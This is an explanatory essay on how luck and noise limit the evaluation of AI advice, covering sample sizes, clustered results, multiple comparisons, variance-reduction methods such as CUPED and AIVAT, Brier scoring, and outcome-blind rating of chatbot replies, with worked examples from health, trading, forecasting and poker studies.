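| Success: 70% against 60% | 10 points | 354 |
| Success: 65% against 60% | 5 points | about 1,470 |
| Success: 61% against 60% | 1 point | about 37,500 |
| Serious harm: 1.0% against 0.8% | 0.2 points | about 35,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The last row needs fewer people than the row above it, even though its gap is only a fifth as wide, because a rare event varies less from person to person. Even so, that comparison would include only about 350 injuries in one group and 280 in the other. With 1,000 people in each group, we would expect 10 injuries in one and 8 in the other, and the higher-risk group could easily have fewer.

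The formula assumes that everyone acts on the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 75% reported following GPT-4o's personal advice. If only 75% follow the advice here, and the others recover half the time whichever advice they ignored, the success rates are 65% and 57.5%, and the number needed in each group rises from 354 to about 660.

The figure of 37,500 people per group also assumes that chance decides who gets which advice. If people with worse backs prefer one chatbot, its success rate will be lower for a reason unrelated to its advice, and a larger sample will only make the misleading figure more precise. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find enough people more easily than it can learn what happened to them, especially if people with complaints are more likely to reply to a follow-up message.

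### Results on a scale

Many results are amounts rather than successes and failures, such as a pain score or a year's profit. The formula then uses the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average, and d, the true difference between the two groups' averages:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² ÷ d²

If pain scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an improvement of half a point is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 390 people in each group. Detecting a quarter of a point takes about 1,570.

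Readers can also use a finished study's 95% interval to work out the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting. That effect is 2.8 standard errors, and the interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the detectable effect is about 0.7 times the width of the interval, whatever the estimate is.

Investors use their own version of this calculation to judge a portfolio. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above what cash earns, divided by the volatility (the standard deviation of those yearly returns). A portfolio that beats cash by 8 points a year on average, with a volatility of 16 points, has a ratio of 0.5. After T years, the standard error of the average is the volatility divided by √T, so the average is Sharpe ratio × √T standard errors above zero. This number is the t-statistic. The magazine Financial Advisor recommends that investors calculate it as a simple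 way to account for the length of a track record.

A t-statistic of 2 is usually taken as a sign that a return is more than luck. A portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach it on average, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. The t-statistic will still be below 2 about half the time after 16 years, and 80% power would take about 31 years. In any single year, the portfolio has about a 31% chance of doing worse than cash. A broad share index can have a similar ratio without any advice, so someone judging a financial adviser should measure the return above such an index, which usually gives a smaller ratio.

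### Cases that share their luck

These formulas treat every case as independent. Suppose a health insurer offers a chatbot at 20 clinics and follows 50 back-pain patients at each. A clinic with an excellent physiotherapist will have more recoveries among all its patients, so the 50 results partly repeat the same piece of luck. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

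effective sample size = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here N is the total number of cases, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. With 1,000 patients, clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 patients give about as much information as 170 independent patients.

With an average success rate of 70%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the clinics' own rates typically differ from the average by about 14 points. If the insurer compared this chatbot with another one at 20 different clinics, it could reliably detect a gap of about 14 points. With 1,000 independent patients for each chatbot, it could detect a gap of 6 points.

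Adding patients at the same clinics hardly helps. With 20 clinics and this correlation, even an unlimited number of patients would be worth no more than 200. Spreading the 1,000 patients over 100 clinics, with ten at each, would make them worth about 530. (If both chatbots served patients at every clinic, the clinics' luck would affect both and largely cancel.)

Financial advice is an extreme case because savers' results all depend on the same market. If the market accounts for half of the variation in those results, the correlation between any two savers' results is 0.5, and a million savers who took the same advice in the same year provide only as much evidence as two independent savers. If a chatbot told them all to buy shares before a good year, they would all be satisfied, but their gains would be almost no evidence of its skill.

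### The best of many advisers

Luck also misleads evaluators who look at many advisers and study only the best. If 100 equally good advisers each have a 60% chance of success per case and each handle 20 cases, the typical adviser succeeds in 12. An adviser chosen beforehand has a 1.6% chance of succeeding in 17 or more, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 100 will. The top adviser will therefore score about 17, or 85%, through luck alone, and will probably succeed in about 12 of the next 20 cases.

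A larger record shrinks the illusion but doesn't remove it. If each of the 100 advisers had 354 cases, the luckiest would still score about 66% or 67%. One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more candidates, usually by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of candidates. With 100 advisers the threshold becomes 0.05%, and in this example only a perfect 20 out of 20 would pass. A simpler remedy is to give the leading advisers new cases and judge them only on those. The same caution applies when a developer tries 100 wordings of a chatbot's instructions and keeps the one with the best results.

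### Two trials of AI advice

Luettgau and colleagues combined each person's answers to several well-being questionnaires into one score. They did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, but chose a sample size similar to those of earlier studies. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a trial in Kenya in 2023, which is a long time ago by the standards of AI (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They gave about half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp, and gave the others a business guide that almost nobody used.

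The table applies the 0.7 rule to both trials. Effects are in standard deviations (roughly, for well-being), and by convention 0.2 is a small effect.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal advice against a chat about hobbies, 2–3 weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Luettgau and colleagues: advice with access to personal details against advice without | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.05 |
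| Otis and colleagues: AI mentor against guide, all owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Otis and colleagues: owners with stronger businesses at the start | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Otis and colleagues: owners with weaker businesses at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.09 |

The British trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average benefit, though a larger comparison group would have made it more sensitive. Luettgau and colleagues divided people evenly among nine conditions, only one of which was the chat about hobbies, so about 240 people at follow-up served as the comparison for nearly 2,000. With groups this uneven, the smallest difference they could have detected from final scores alone was about 0.19. They instead compared the changes in each person's score, which lowered the detectable difference to 0.08 because these scores are very stable over a few weeks.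 The test of personal details was more sensitive because it split the advised people in half.

A month-long experiment with AI companions had similar precision. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users had an effect of 0.00 on their emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05). The experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.07.

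A tiny average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If one person in ten gained 0.4 standard deviations from the advice and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.04, the upper end of the British trial's interval. The score also combined answers about sleep, mood, work and social life, so following good advice about a sore shoulder might change only a few of them. Of the people who talked about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, so the trial compared two kinds of conversation rather than advice with no advice.

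The trial was much less sensitive to harm. In each condition, about 6–8% of people worsened enough to enter the clinical range on short tests for depression or anxiety, with similar rates whether or not they had received personal advice. But the comparison group was so small that the trial would have reliably detected a difference only if advice had raised the rate from 7% to about 12%. Detecting a rise from 7% to 8% would take about 10,900 people in each of two equal groups. Among a million users, that rise would mean 10,000 more people getting worse. The trial also could not have measured the effects of potentially harmful replies, because a filter removed them before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

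The Kenyan trial measured a noisier outcome. Monthly profits before it began ranged from about 2,650 shillings near the bottom of the sample to more than 55,000 near the top, so Otis and colleagues committed in advance to reducing the noise. They combined revenue and profit into one index, surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times after it started, and adjusted for earlier performance. These steps lowered the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect from about 0.22 standard deviations, for a plain comparison of 640 people, to 0.16.

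Based on how Otis and colleagues convert their estimates into money, 0.16 is a change of about 13% in business performance. An AI mentor that raised takings by 5% would be valuable to a small shop, but this trial would probably have missed it. Detecting it reliably would have taken more than 4,000 owners. About 15% of those offered the mentor never used it, which diluted any effect further. The average was also sensitive to extreme results. Capping the most extreme 5% of results instead of 1% moved the estimate from 0.05 to −0.01.

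Their main finding was that the mentor seemed to help stronger businesses, by about 15%, and hurt weaker ones, by about 8%. These effects would almost cancel out in the average. The trial had a good chance of detecting the loss because results varied less among weaker businesses. But if the true gain among stronger businesses had been exactly 15%, the trial would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

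This comparison also involves choosing the best of several. Otis and colleagues had planned to split the owners by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT, and only the split by earlier performance mattered. Three tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, so the threshold should be about 1.7%. The main estimate of the gap between stronger and weaker businesses passes, because luck alone would produce a gap that large only 1.3% of the time, but their most conservative check fails at 3.3%. However, a separate machine-learning analysis found strong evidence that the mentor affected some owners differently from others. Estimates that only just pass a threshold also tend to be too large, because they include the luck that helped them pass. The main estimate was 0.27, while the published version, *The Uneven Impact of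 Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the gap at just over 0.20.

### Contests between trading models

Some developers and researchers let language models trade and rank them by their returns, but a few months of returns provide very little evidence of how good a model's financial advice is. Wang (2026) notes in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that one live contest lasted 50 days. Over 50 trading days, a model would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

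Live contests also happen only once, so nobody can check whether the winner would win again. Wang instead ran a backtest, which replays past markets and shows the models only the news available at the time. Six models traded 56 large American stocks through the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each run began with $100,000 and covered most of a year or slightly more than a year, and the models made decisions every fifth trading day.

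Two runs of the same model in the same period, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. The 5.2-point gap implies that a model's runs have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, if the runs are normally distributed. Separating two models whose true averages differ by 4 points would take about 21 runs of each. Those runs would average out the models' own randomness, but averaging out luck in the market would take more years of data, because all the runs cover the same year.

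A year of returns can depend heavily on luck. Wang found that the 95% interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, which matches the investors' formula for a single year. He also estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the run earned merely by holding the market and certain styles of stock, with a standard error of about 7.2% a year. An alpha would have to be about 20% a year to be detectable with 80% power in one run. A model with a true alpha of 2%, which many investors would be glad to have, would need about 52 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

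The 91 runs together are more informative, though far less so than 91 independent years would be. Runs of the same model in the same period share most of their luck, so Wang treated them as 18 combinations of model and period. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The study could have detected an average alpha of about 3.4% in either direction. It can't rule out a small edge for one of the six models, but it is good evidence that they don't share a large one.

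A seller could still have found winners among the runs. Wang compared each run's decisions with 1,000 versions that replaced the model's stock picks with random stocks from the same sector. Seven of the 91 runs beat at least 95% of their random versions, and chance alone would produce four or five. But six runs did worse than 95% of theirs, so an advertisement that accurately described only the first seven would be useless as evidence of skill.

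*Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a live contest in which six language models traded real money for 57 days on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. All six lost money on the Kalshi exchange, between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, another exchange, the same models lost an average of 1.1% over the same period. The average result therefore differed by more than 21 percentage points between the exchanges, while the best and worst models on Kalshi were fewer than 15 points apart. The six losses are also not independent evidence, because the models traded on the same exchange in the same weeks. The paper's conclusion that the amount of research a model did had no correlation with its results is also weak, because if each model counts once, a correlation among six models has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Four newer models traded for only three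 days, without real money.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose scoring forecasts directly because profit also depends on the size and timing of bets. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the squared gap between the probability a model states and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In their example, the market puts an event at 60%, a model says 80%, and the event happens. The market's error is 0.16 and the model's is 0.04, so the model beats the market by 0.12. If the event had not happened, the model would have done worse than the market by 0.28. Even if 80% is exactly right, the model will do that much worse one time in five, and its average advantage will be only 0.04.

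Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average gain of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions. That is a large edge, since even a model whose probabilities were always exactly right would gain 0.02 only if the market's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. They estimate that an edge half as large would take about four times as many questions.

Forecasting contests don't always have enough cases to average out luck. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models forecast the 104 matches of the football World Cup, and Claude finished first with 897 points, 84 ahead of the last model. The researchers then drew 10,000 random samples of the matches, with some repeated and others left out, to see how often the order would change. Claude finished first in 53.6% of the samples. That figure probably overstates how reliably Claude would win, because every sample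 came from the same tournament in which Claude had come first.

Claude finished 22 points ahead of GPT, with an interval from −49 to 94. By the 0.7 rule, the tournament could reliably detect only a gap of about 100 points or more between those two, which is larger than the gap between first and last place. If the true gap is 22 points, confirming it would take about 22 tournaments of this size. The World Cup takes place only every four years, and developers usually replace their models within months.

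## Taking luck out of the record

An evaluator who can't wait for 22 World Cups has to learn more from each result, which is possible because some of the luck comes from sources the evaluator can measure or calculate.

### Splitting the variance

Advice A's 70% success rate is an average over patients with very different chances of recovery. Suppose half of them have had back pain for a few weeks, and 95% of these recover. The other half have had it for years, and 45% of these recover. The variance of one patient's result is 0.21. The difference between the groups contributes 0.0625 of this, because each group's success rate is 25 percentage points from the average and 0.25² = 0.0625. Variation among patients in the same group contributes the other 0.1475, which is the average of 0.0475 for recent pain and 0.2475 for long-standing pain.

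total variance = variance between kinds of case + average variance within each kind

R², the share of variance that known features explain, is 0.0625 ÷ 0.21 here, or about 30%. Neither the explained part nor the rest is evidence about the advice, but the evaluator can predict the explained part and so remove it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variation in AI models' scores in the same way. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, and two-thirds of the variance comes from the model's changing answers. Asking each question twice and averaging the scores cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the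 questions still differ in difficulty.

Someone evaluating a chatbot as a whole can likewise ask it each user's question several times. Miller advises against turning down the chatbot's randomness setting instead, because that changes the system being tested. In one of his examples, removing the randomness makes a model always pass some questions and always fail the rest, which triples the variance between questions.

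### Adjusting for what was known beforehand

Suppose chance puts 55 patients with recent pain among the 100 who follow advice A, and only 45 among the 100 who follow advice B. Patients with recent pain recover 50 points more often, so the uneven mix adds 5 points to A's lead. The evaluator can remove this advantage by adjusting each result:

adjusted result = result − θ × (feature − average of the feature)

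The feature is 1 for recent pain and 0 for long-standing pain, so its average is 0.5. The best value of θ is the covariance of the feature and the result (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the feature. Here θ is 0.5, so a patient who recovers counts as 0.75 of a success if the pain was recent and 1.25 if it was long-standing.

The adjustment reduces the variance by the share R², which for a single feature is the square of its correlation with the result. If known features explain 30% of the variance for both pieces of advice, the evaluator needs 248 people in each group instead of 354. (Length of pain explains slightly less of the variance for B if B works 10 points less often than A in both kinds of patient, which makes the number about 255.)

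Internet companies call this method CUPED and use it when they test changes to their websites. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the best θ. The feature is usually each user's earlier behaviour. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the example of people with broadband, whose pages loaded faster than those of people on dial-up before any change to the site. Otis and colleagues used the same idea when they adjusted for the Kenyan owners' earlier business performance.

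The method relies on assigning the advice at random. As *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (2023) explains, any difference between randomised groups before the experiment is noise, so removing it can't remove an effect of the advice. If patients choose their own chatbot, the adjustment corrects for how long they have been in pain but not for anything the evaluator didn't record. It also helps little when there are no earlier data or when those data don't predict the result, which *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) describes as common. A feature whose correlation with the result is 0.2 explains only 4% of the variance and reduces 354 to 340.

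Adjusting for something the advice changed is a worse mistake. Suppose advice A is an easier exercise routine than B, so 75% of A's patients keep it up and only 50% of B's do. With either routine, 80% of those who keep it up recover, and 40% of the others do. The overall recovery rates are then 70% for A and 60% for B, as before, and A's whole lead comes from being easier to keep up. An evaluator who adjusts for whether patients did their exercises will find no difference between A and B. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) states that a feature used for adjustment must be independent of who received which treatment. Facts recorded before the advice meet that condition in a randomised trial.

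### Comparing advisers on the same cases

An evaluator can remove the difficulty of a case without measuring it by giving the same case to both advisers. The variance of the gap between their results is then:

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × correlation × √(variance of A × variance of B)

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.24 − 0.22, or about 0.23, and the evaluator needs about 177 cases with results for both A and B, instead of 354 in each of two groups. At that correlation, A alone succeeds in about 17% of cases and B alone in 7%. If the results were independent, the figures would be 28% and 18%, and the extra disagreements would be noise.

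This helps only if the correlation is positive. If one remedy tends to work where the other fails, the evaluator could need as many as 540 cases.

The harder requirement is seeing the results of both pieces of advice. A patient can't follow both for the same six weeks and report on each separately. But two models can forecast the same election, and an evaluator can look up how two portfolios would have done in the same market, as long as the trades would have been too small to move prices.

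Researchers who evaluate AI forecasters have good reason to compare them on the same questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in forecasters' scores to question difficulty. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven models on 40 questions and traced 85% of the variance to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to measure the model's share well, but the question also mattered far more than the model in two other question sets.

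Murphy tested his own forecasting agent on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. On a 100-point accuracy index it scored 73.3, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5. However, the questions came in two sets, and Grok had answered only the first, on which Murphy's agent also did worse than on the second. On the questions both answered, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to luck.

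A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI models, at least on tests with right answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the variance of one model alone. Separate sets of questions would give twice that variance, so using the same questions for both models cuts it by about half, which is the reduction a correlation of 0.5 produces. (Miller says the reduction at that correlation is a third, but his own formula gives a half.) On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and by 8 points if the evaluator uses it. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

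### Replacing a result with its expected value

Poker players sometimes bet all their chips before the dealer has turned over the last cards. Nobody has any decisions left to make, so the rest of the hand is luck with known odds. Suppose a player has put in $100 of a $200 pot and has an 80% chance of winning. She will end up $100 ahead or $100 behind, but if she wants to know how well she is playing, she can record the expected value in either case, 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60.

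Using the average value in place of the result would also have helped the students who judged Baron and Hershey's gambles. An 80% chance of $300 is worth $240 on average, which is $40 more than the certain $200, whether or not the gamble wins.

The odds have to be right. If the poker player's true chance of winning were 60%, the correct entry would be $20, so an evaluator who recorded $60 would be wrong by $40 on every such hand, and the error would not average out over many hands. Anyone can calculate poker odds from the cards, but nobody can calculate the odds for a career move or a marriage. The odds are known for some inherited diseases. When both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each pregnancy has a 25% chance of producing an affected child, so an evaluator can count that 25% risk against an adviser who told the parents not to bother with a test, whether or not their child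 is affected.

Luck also affects a poker hand before anyone bets everything. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for it at every step where the odds are known. It uses a value function, an estimate of how much a player can expect to win from each position. At each step, the correction is the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, minus the estimated value after the card that did.

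Suppose one card in four would make a player's position worth $80, and the other three would make it worth −$20. The average is $5. The correction for luck is this average minus the position's value after the card is dealt, so it is 5 − 80 = −$75 if the helpful card comes and 5 + 20 = $25 if it doesn't. A player who gets the helpful card and wins $100 is therefore credited with $25. The corrections average zero, since 0.25 × (−75) + 0.75 × 25 = 0, so they don't bias the results over many hands. This would still be true if the estimates of $80 and −$20 were wrong, but the corrections would remove less luck.

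AIVAT also corrects for the luck in a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows their probabilities, as the developer of a poker program does. It also averages over other cards the player could have held. In a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em, a popular form of poker, it reduced the standard deviation of the results by 68%, from about 26 chips to 8, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it by only 18%. AIVAT would have been useful in an earlier match in which a program called Claudico lost heavily to professionals over 80,000 hands, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

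Later, a program called Pluribus lost money overall against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than they did (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). Sandholm helped build Pluribus. An evaluator who counted only the money would have concluded that Pluribus had played worse.

Researchers now use AIVAT on language models that play poker, including in a public test, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that 5,000 corrected hands were as informative as about 150,000 raw ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, playing 150,000 hands would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) found that the correction reduced variance by a median factor of 54 for 15 language-model agents over 71,439 hands.

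Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. By fitting the value function to the Pluribus hands they were evaluating, they could make the same data show that every player had won, or that every player had lost. In another version all 14 players came out ahead by more than two big blinds (compulsory opening bets) a hand, although one player's winnings are another's losses. Even a tenth of a big blind a hand is an immense win rate. The researchers conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before seeing the data. Li and colleagues let it learn during the evaluation, but only from earlier hands.

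Reducing noise doesn't make it safe to stop as soon as one side is ahead. Li and colleagues simulated comparisons with no real difference, in which an evaluator kept checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopped at the first favourable result. The evaluator declared a difference in 61% of them. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a wider interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all checks at once. With this method, an evaluator needed a median of 74 times as many raw hands as corrected ones to measure a win rate to within one big blind. That figure relies on an approximation for long runs. With an exact version the ratio was only 1.37, because the width of the exact interval depends largely on the biggest possible payoff.

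### Scoring stated probabilities

When a chatbot tells a patient he has a 70% chance of recovering, an evaluator can score that forecast. The usual measure, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also use, is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and always saying 50% scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes. The table compares two forecasts for the same patients, 70% of whom recover.

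| | Chatbot says 70% | Chatbot says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The patient recovers | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The patient does not recover | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average over many patients | 0.21 | 0.25 |

After any one recovery, the overconfident chatbot, which says 90%, looks better than the one that says 70%, but in the long run it does no better than a chatbot that always says 50%. Forecasting 70% averages 0.21 for these patients, and any other forecast would average more unless it could tell them apart. Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and forecasters expect to do best on them by stating what they believe. Because of luck, it would still take about 165 patients to reliably detect the difference between the 70% and 90% chatbots, and about 660 if the second chatbot said 80%.

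A raw Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were. An event can be uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours ahead, so *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the market's price at the time of the forecast as a baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of recent forecasts by other people. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score on each question, and sorts questions into easy and hard by how uncertain the combined forecast was. That measure does not use the result, so an unlikely outcome doesn't turn an easy question into a hard one.

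Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example of what an average score can hide. Half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing useful about the 50% events, and scores 0.125. Another knows nothing useful about the rare events but improves its score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives it a better overall score of about 0.1. Most people would rather have the first forecaster for advice about dangerous symptoms.

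A forecaster who is good at separating events that happen from events that don't can also get a good Brier score despite being overconfident, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out. A user deciding whether a 5% risk is worth avoiding needs the 5% to be accurate. The choice of score can even reverse a ranking. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models did better than less capable ones on the Brier score for whether a quantity would pass one threshold. The same forecasts did worse on a score that covered the whole range of possible values, including extreme ones.

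Forecasters can also gamble. Suppose every question in a contest depends on who wins a 50-50 election. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. One who bets everything on a single candidate scores 0 or 1, so the gambler's average is 0.5, which is worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If several gamblers enter, one will probably win. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

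Researchers often use past questions to avoid waiting for results, but knowledge of those results can then bias the test. Jenkins and Cardei gave models increasingly detailed briefings, written by another language model, about settled questions. The full briefing raised the average probability the models gave to the true outcome from 52% to 69% when the writer knew the answers, but only to 57% when the writer didn't. A check had found wording that gave away the answer in under 2% of the material. The writer who knew the answers may have chosen evidence that supported them, though Jenkins and Cardei can't rule out that the other writer simply produced weaker briefings.

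### Averaging over simulated futures

If a computer can simulate what happens after the advice, the evaluator can run the same case many times. Averaging k runs divides the variance from luck within the simulation by k. For a patient with a 70% chance of recovery, one run gives 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. The average of 100 runs is typically within about 5 points of 70%.

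Repeated runs don't remove differences between patients, so the evaluator still needs either many patients or the same patients for both advisers. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to the two kinds of back-pain patient, assuming a perfect simulator in which A's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's for every patient.

| Simulated futures per patient | Patients per group, if each adviser has its own | Patients, if both advisers have the same ones |
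|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | about 255 |
| 4 | about 162 | about 64 |
| 10 | about 124 | about 26 |

With separate groups, the number never falls below about 98, however many futures the evaluator simulates.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers currently score each forecast against one continuation of the game, but propose running many continuations with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against how often the event happens. A forecast of 70% would then be compared with a frequency such as 68% instead of with 0 or 1.

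They can also copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and run the altered copy alongside the original. That shows how both choices turn out, which nobody can see for a real patient.

Running a simulator more times doesn't correct its errors. Suppose it assumes that 80% of B's patients will keep up the harder exercises, when only 50% do. B then appears to work 72% of the time, against 70% for A. A thousand runs per patient would only make the evaluator more confident that B is better, and an adviser trained on the simulated results would learn to recommend B. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Freeciv is a simplified world whose computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to a world of people who adapt. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings on their binary questions and on the real-world questions of ForecastBench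 was 0.43, so the two rankings agreed only loosely.

A simulator of back-pain patients would need a similar check against reality. To confirm its estimate that A beats B by 10 points, evaluators would still have to run the trial with 354 real patients in each group, or 248 with good records from before the advice. The simulator would reduce the need for trials later, if it passed several such checks and evaluators could then trust it on similar advice.

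## Judging the advice as it stood when it was given

Few kinds of advice can be tested in a simulator, and a trial with 354 patients in each group takes time and money. An evaluator can often get an answer sooner with a process rating, which scores the advice itself and ignores the result.

### Rating one conversation

Suppose a warehouse worker writes to a chatbot on 3 March. Her back has hurt for three weeks, and she needs to lift boxes again by mid-April. The chatbot recommends a daily exercise routine (advice A) and says it usually works. Six weeks later she returns to the conversation and says her back still hurts. Her employer, which provides the chatbot, asks a doctor to review the advice.

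The employer starts by giving the doctor only the conversation up to and including the recommendation, and the medical evidence that existed on 3 March. A trial published in May has no bearing on the March advice, even if it shows that A works only half the time. Facts that the woman left out of the conversation are harder to establish as they stood in March. Asking her now is risky, because six more weeks of pain may have changed how she remembers the beginning. Comparing the chatbot's questions with a list that doctors wrote beforehand for anyone with new back pain is safer.

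Someone other than the doctor then removes the result. Besides the complaint, that person has to remove anything else that shows how things went, such as a thumbs-down, a later appointment in her file or a folder name like "complaints". If the doctor reviews only conversations that led to complaints, he knows that all of them ended badly, so the employer should mix in others picked at random. The employer can test for remaining hints by asking him to guess each result. In the earlier example, 95% of patients with recent pain recovered and 45% of those with long-standing pain did, so a doctor who knew only how long each patient had been in pain could guess right 75% of the time. If he is right 95% of the time, he is probably seeing hints.

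Next, before reading the recommendation, the doctor reads the woman's messages and lists her options with their odds. Advice A gives her a 70% chance of recovering in time, and advice B gives her a 60% chance. She could also see a doctor the same day, which most people with three weeks of back pain don't need. But suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who send such a message has a compressed nerve that will cause permanent damage without quick surgery, and that asking about numbness would detect 80% of these cases. Among 100,000 such people, the question would detect 80 of the 100 cases. The best reply therefore includes the question, whether or not this woman has the condition.

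Only then does the doctor read the chatbot's reply and score it, here from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | What the chatbot did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for missing facts | Asked how the pain began, but not about numbness | 1 |
| Weighed the user's aims | Chose the option likelier to work by mid-April and fitted it around her shifts | 4 |
| Gave sound probabilities | Wrote that A "usually works", which would be as true of 55% as of 70% | 2 |
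| Stated its uncertainty | Didn't mention when to give up on the exercises or see a doctor | 1 |

The chatbot chose the better option but gets only 8 points out of 16. The doctor hands in his score before he learns the result, so it would also have been 8 if the woman had recovered. Adding up points lets a reply make up for a dangerous omission by doing well on everything else, so the employer might decide to fail any reply that doesn't ask about numbness.

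HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies written criteria on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the next reply, with a separate list for each conversation. Criteria can carry negative points, so a reply's score suffers for doing something harmful as well as for leaving something out. A language model, GPT-4.1, is used to check which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the share of possible points the reply earned. Most of the conversations are invented, so they have no outcomes that could sway the score, but this also means HealthBench alone can't show whether replies with higher scores do patients more good.

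### Hiding the result or asking people to ignore it

Hiding the result from the doctor takes more work than asking the doctor to ignore it, but it works much better. In the earlier experiments, people who thought results should not affect their judgments were still influenced by them. Telling Nakayashiki's models to judge only by what was known beforehand reduced their errors but did not eliminate them.

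*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) compared withholding the outcome with telling people to guard against hindsight, using a case about a city that could pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of the people who did not know whether a flood would come thought it too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that the flood had come found the city negligent for making that same decision. Verdicts were not significantly different among people who learned of the flood and were also told to guard against hindsight. The comparison is imperfect, because deciding whether a city should pay is a slightly different task from deciding whether it was negligent not to, but withholding the outcome was still more effective than the instruction.

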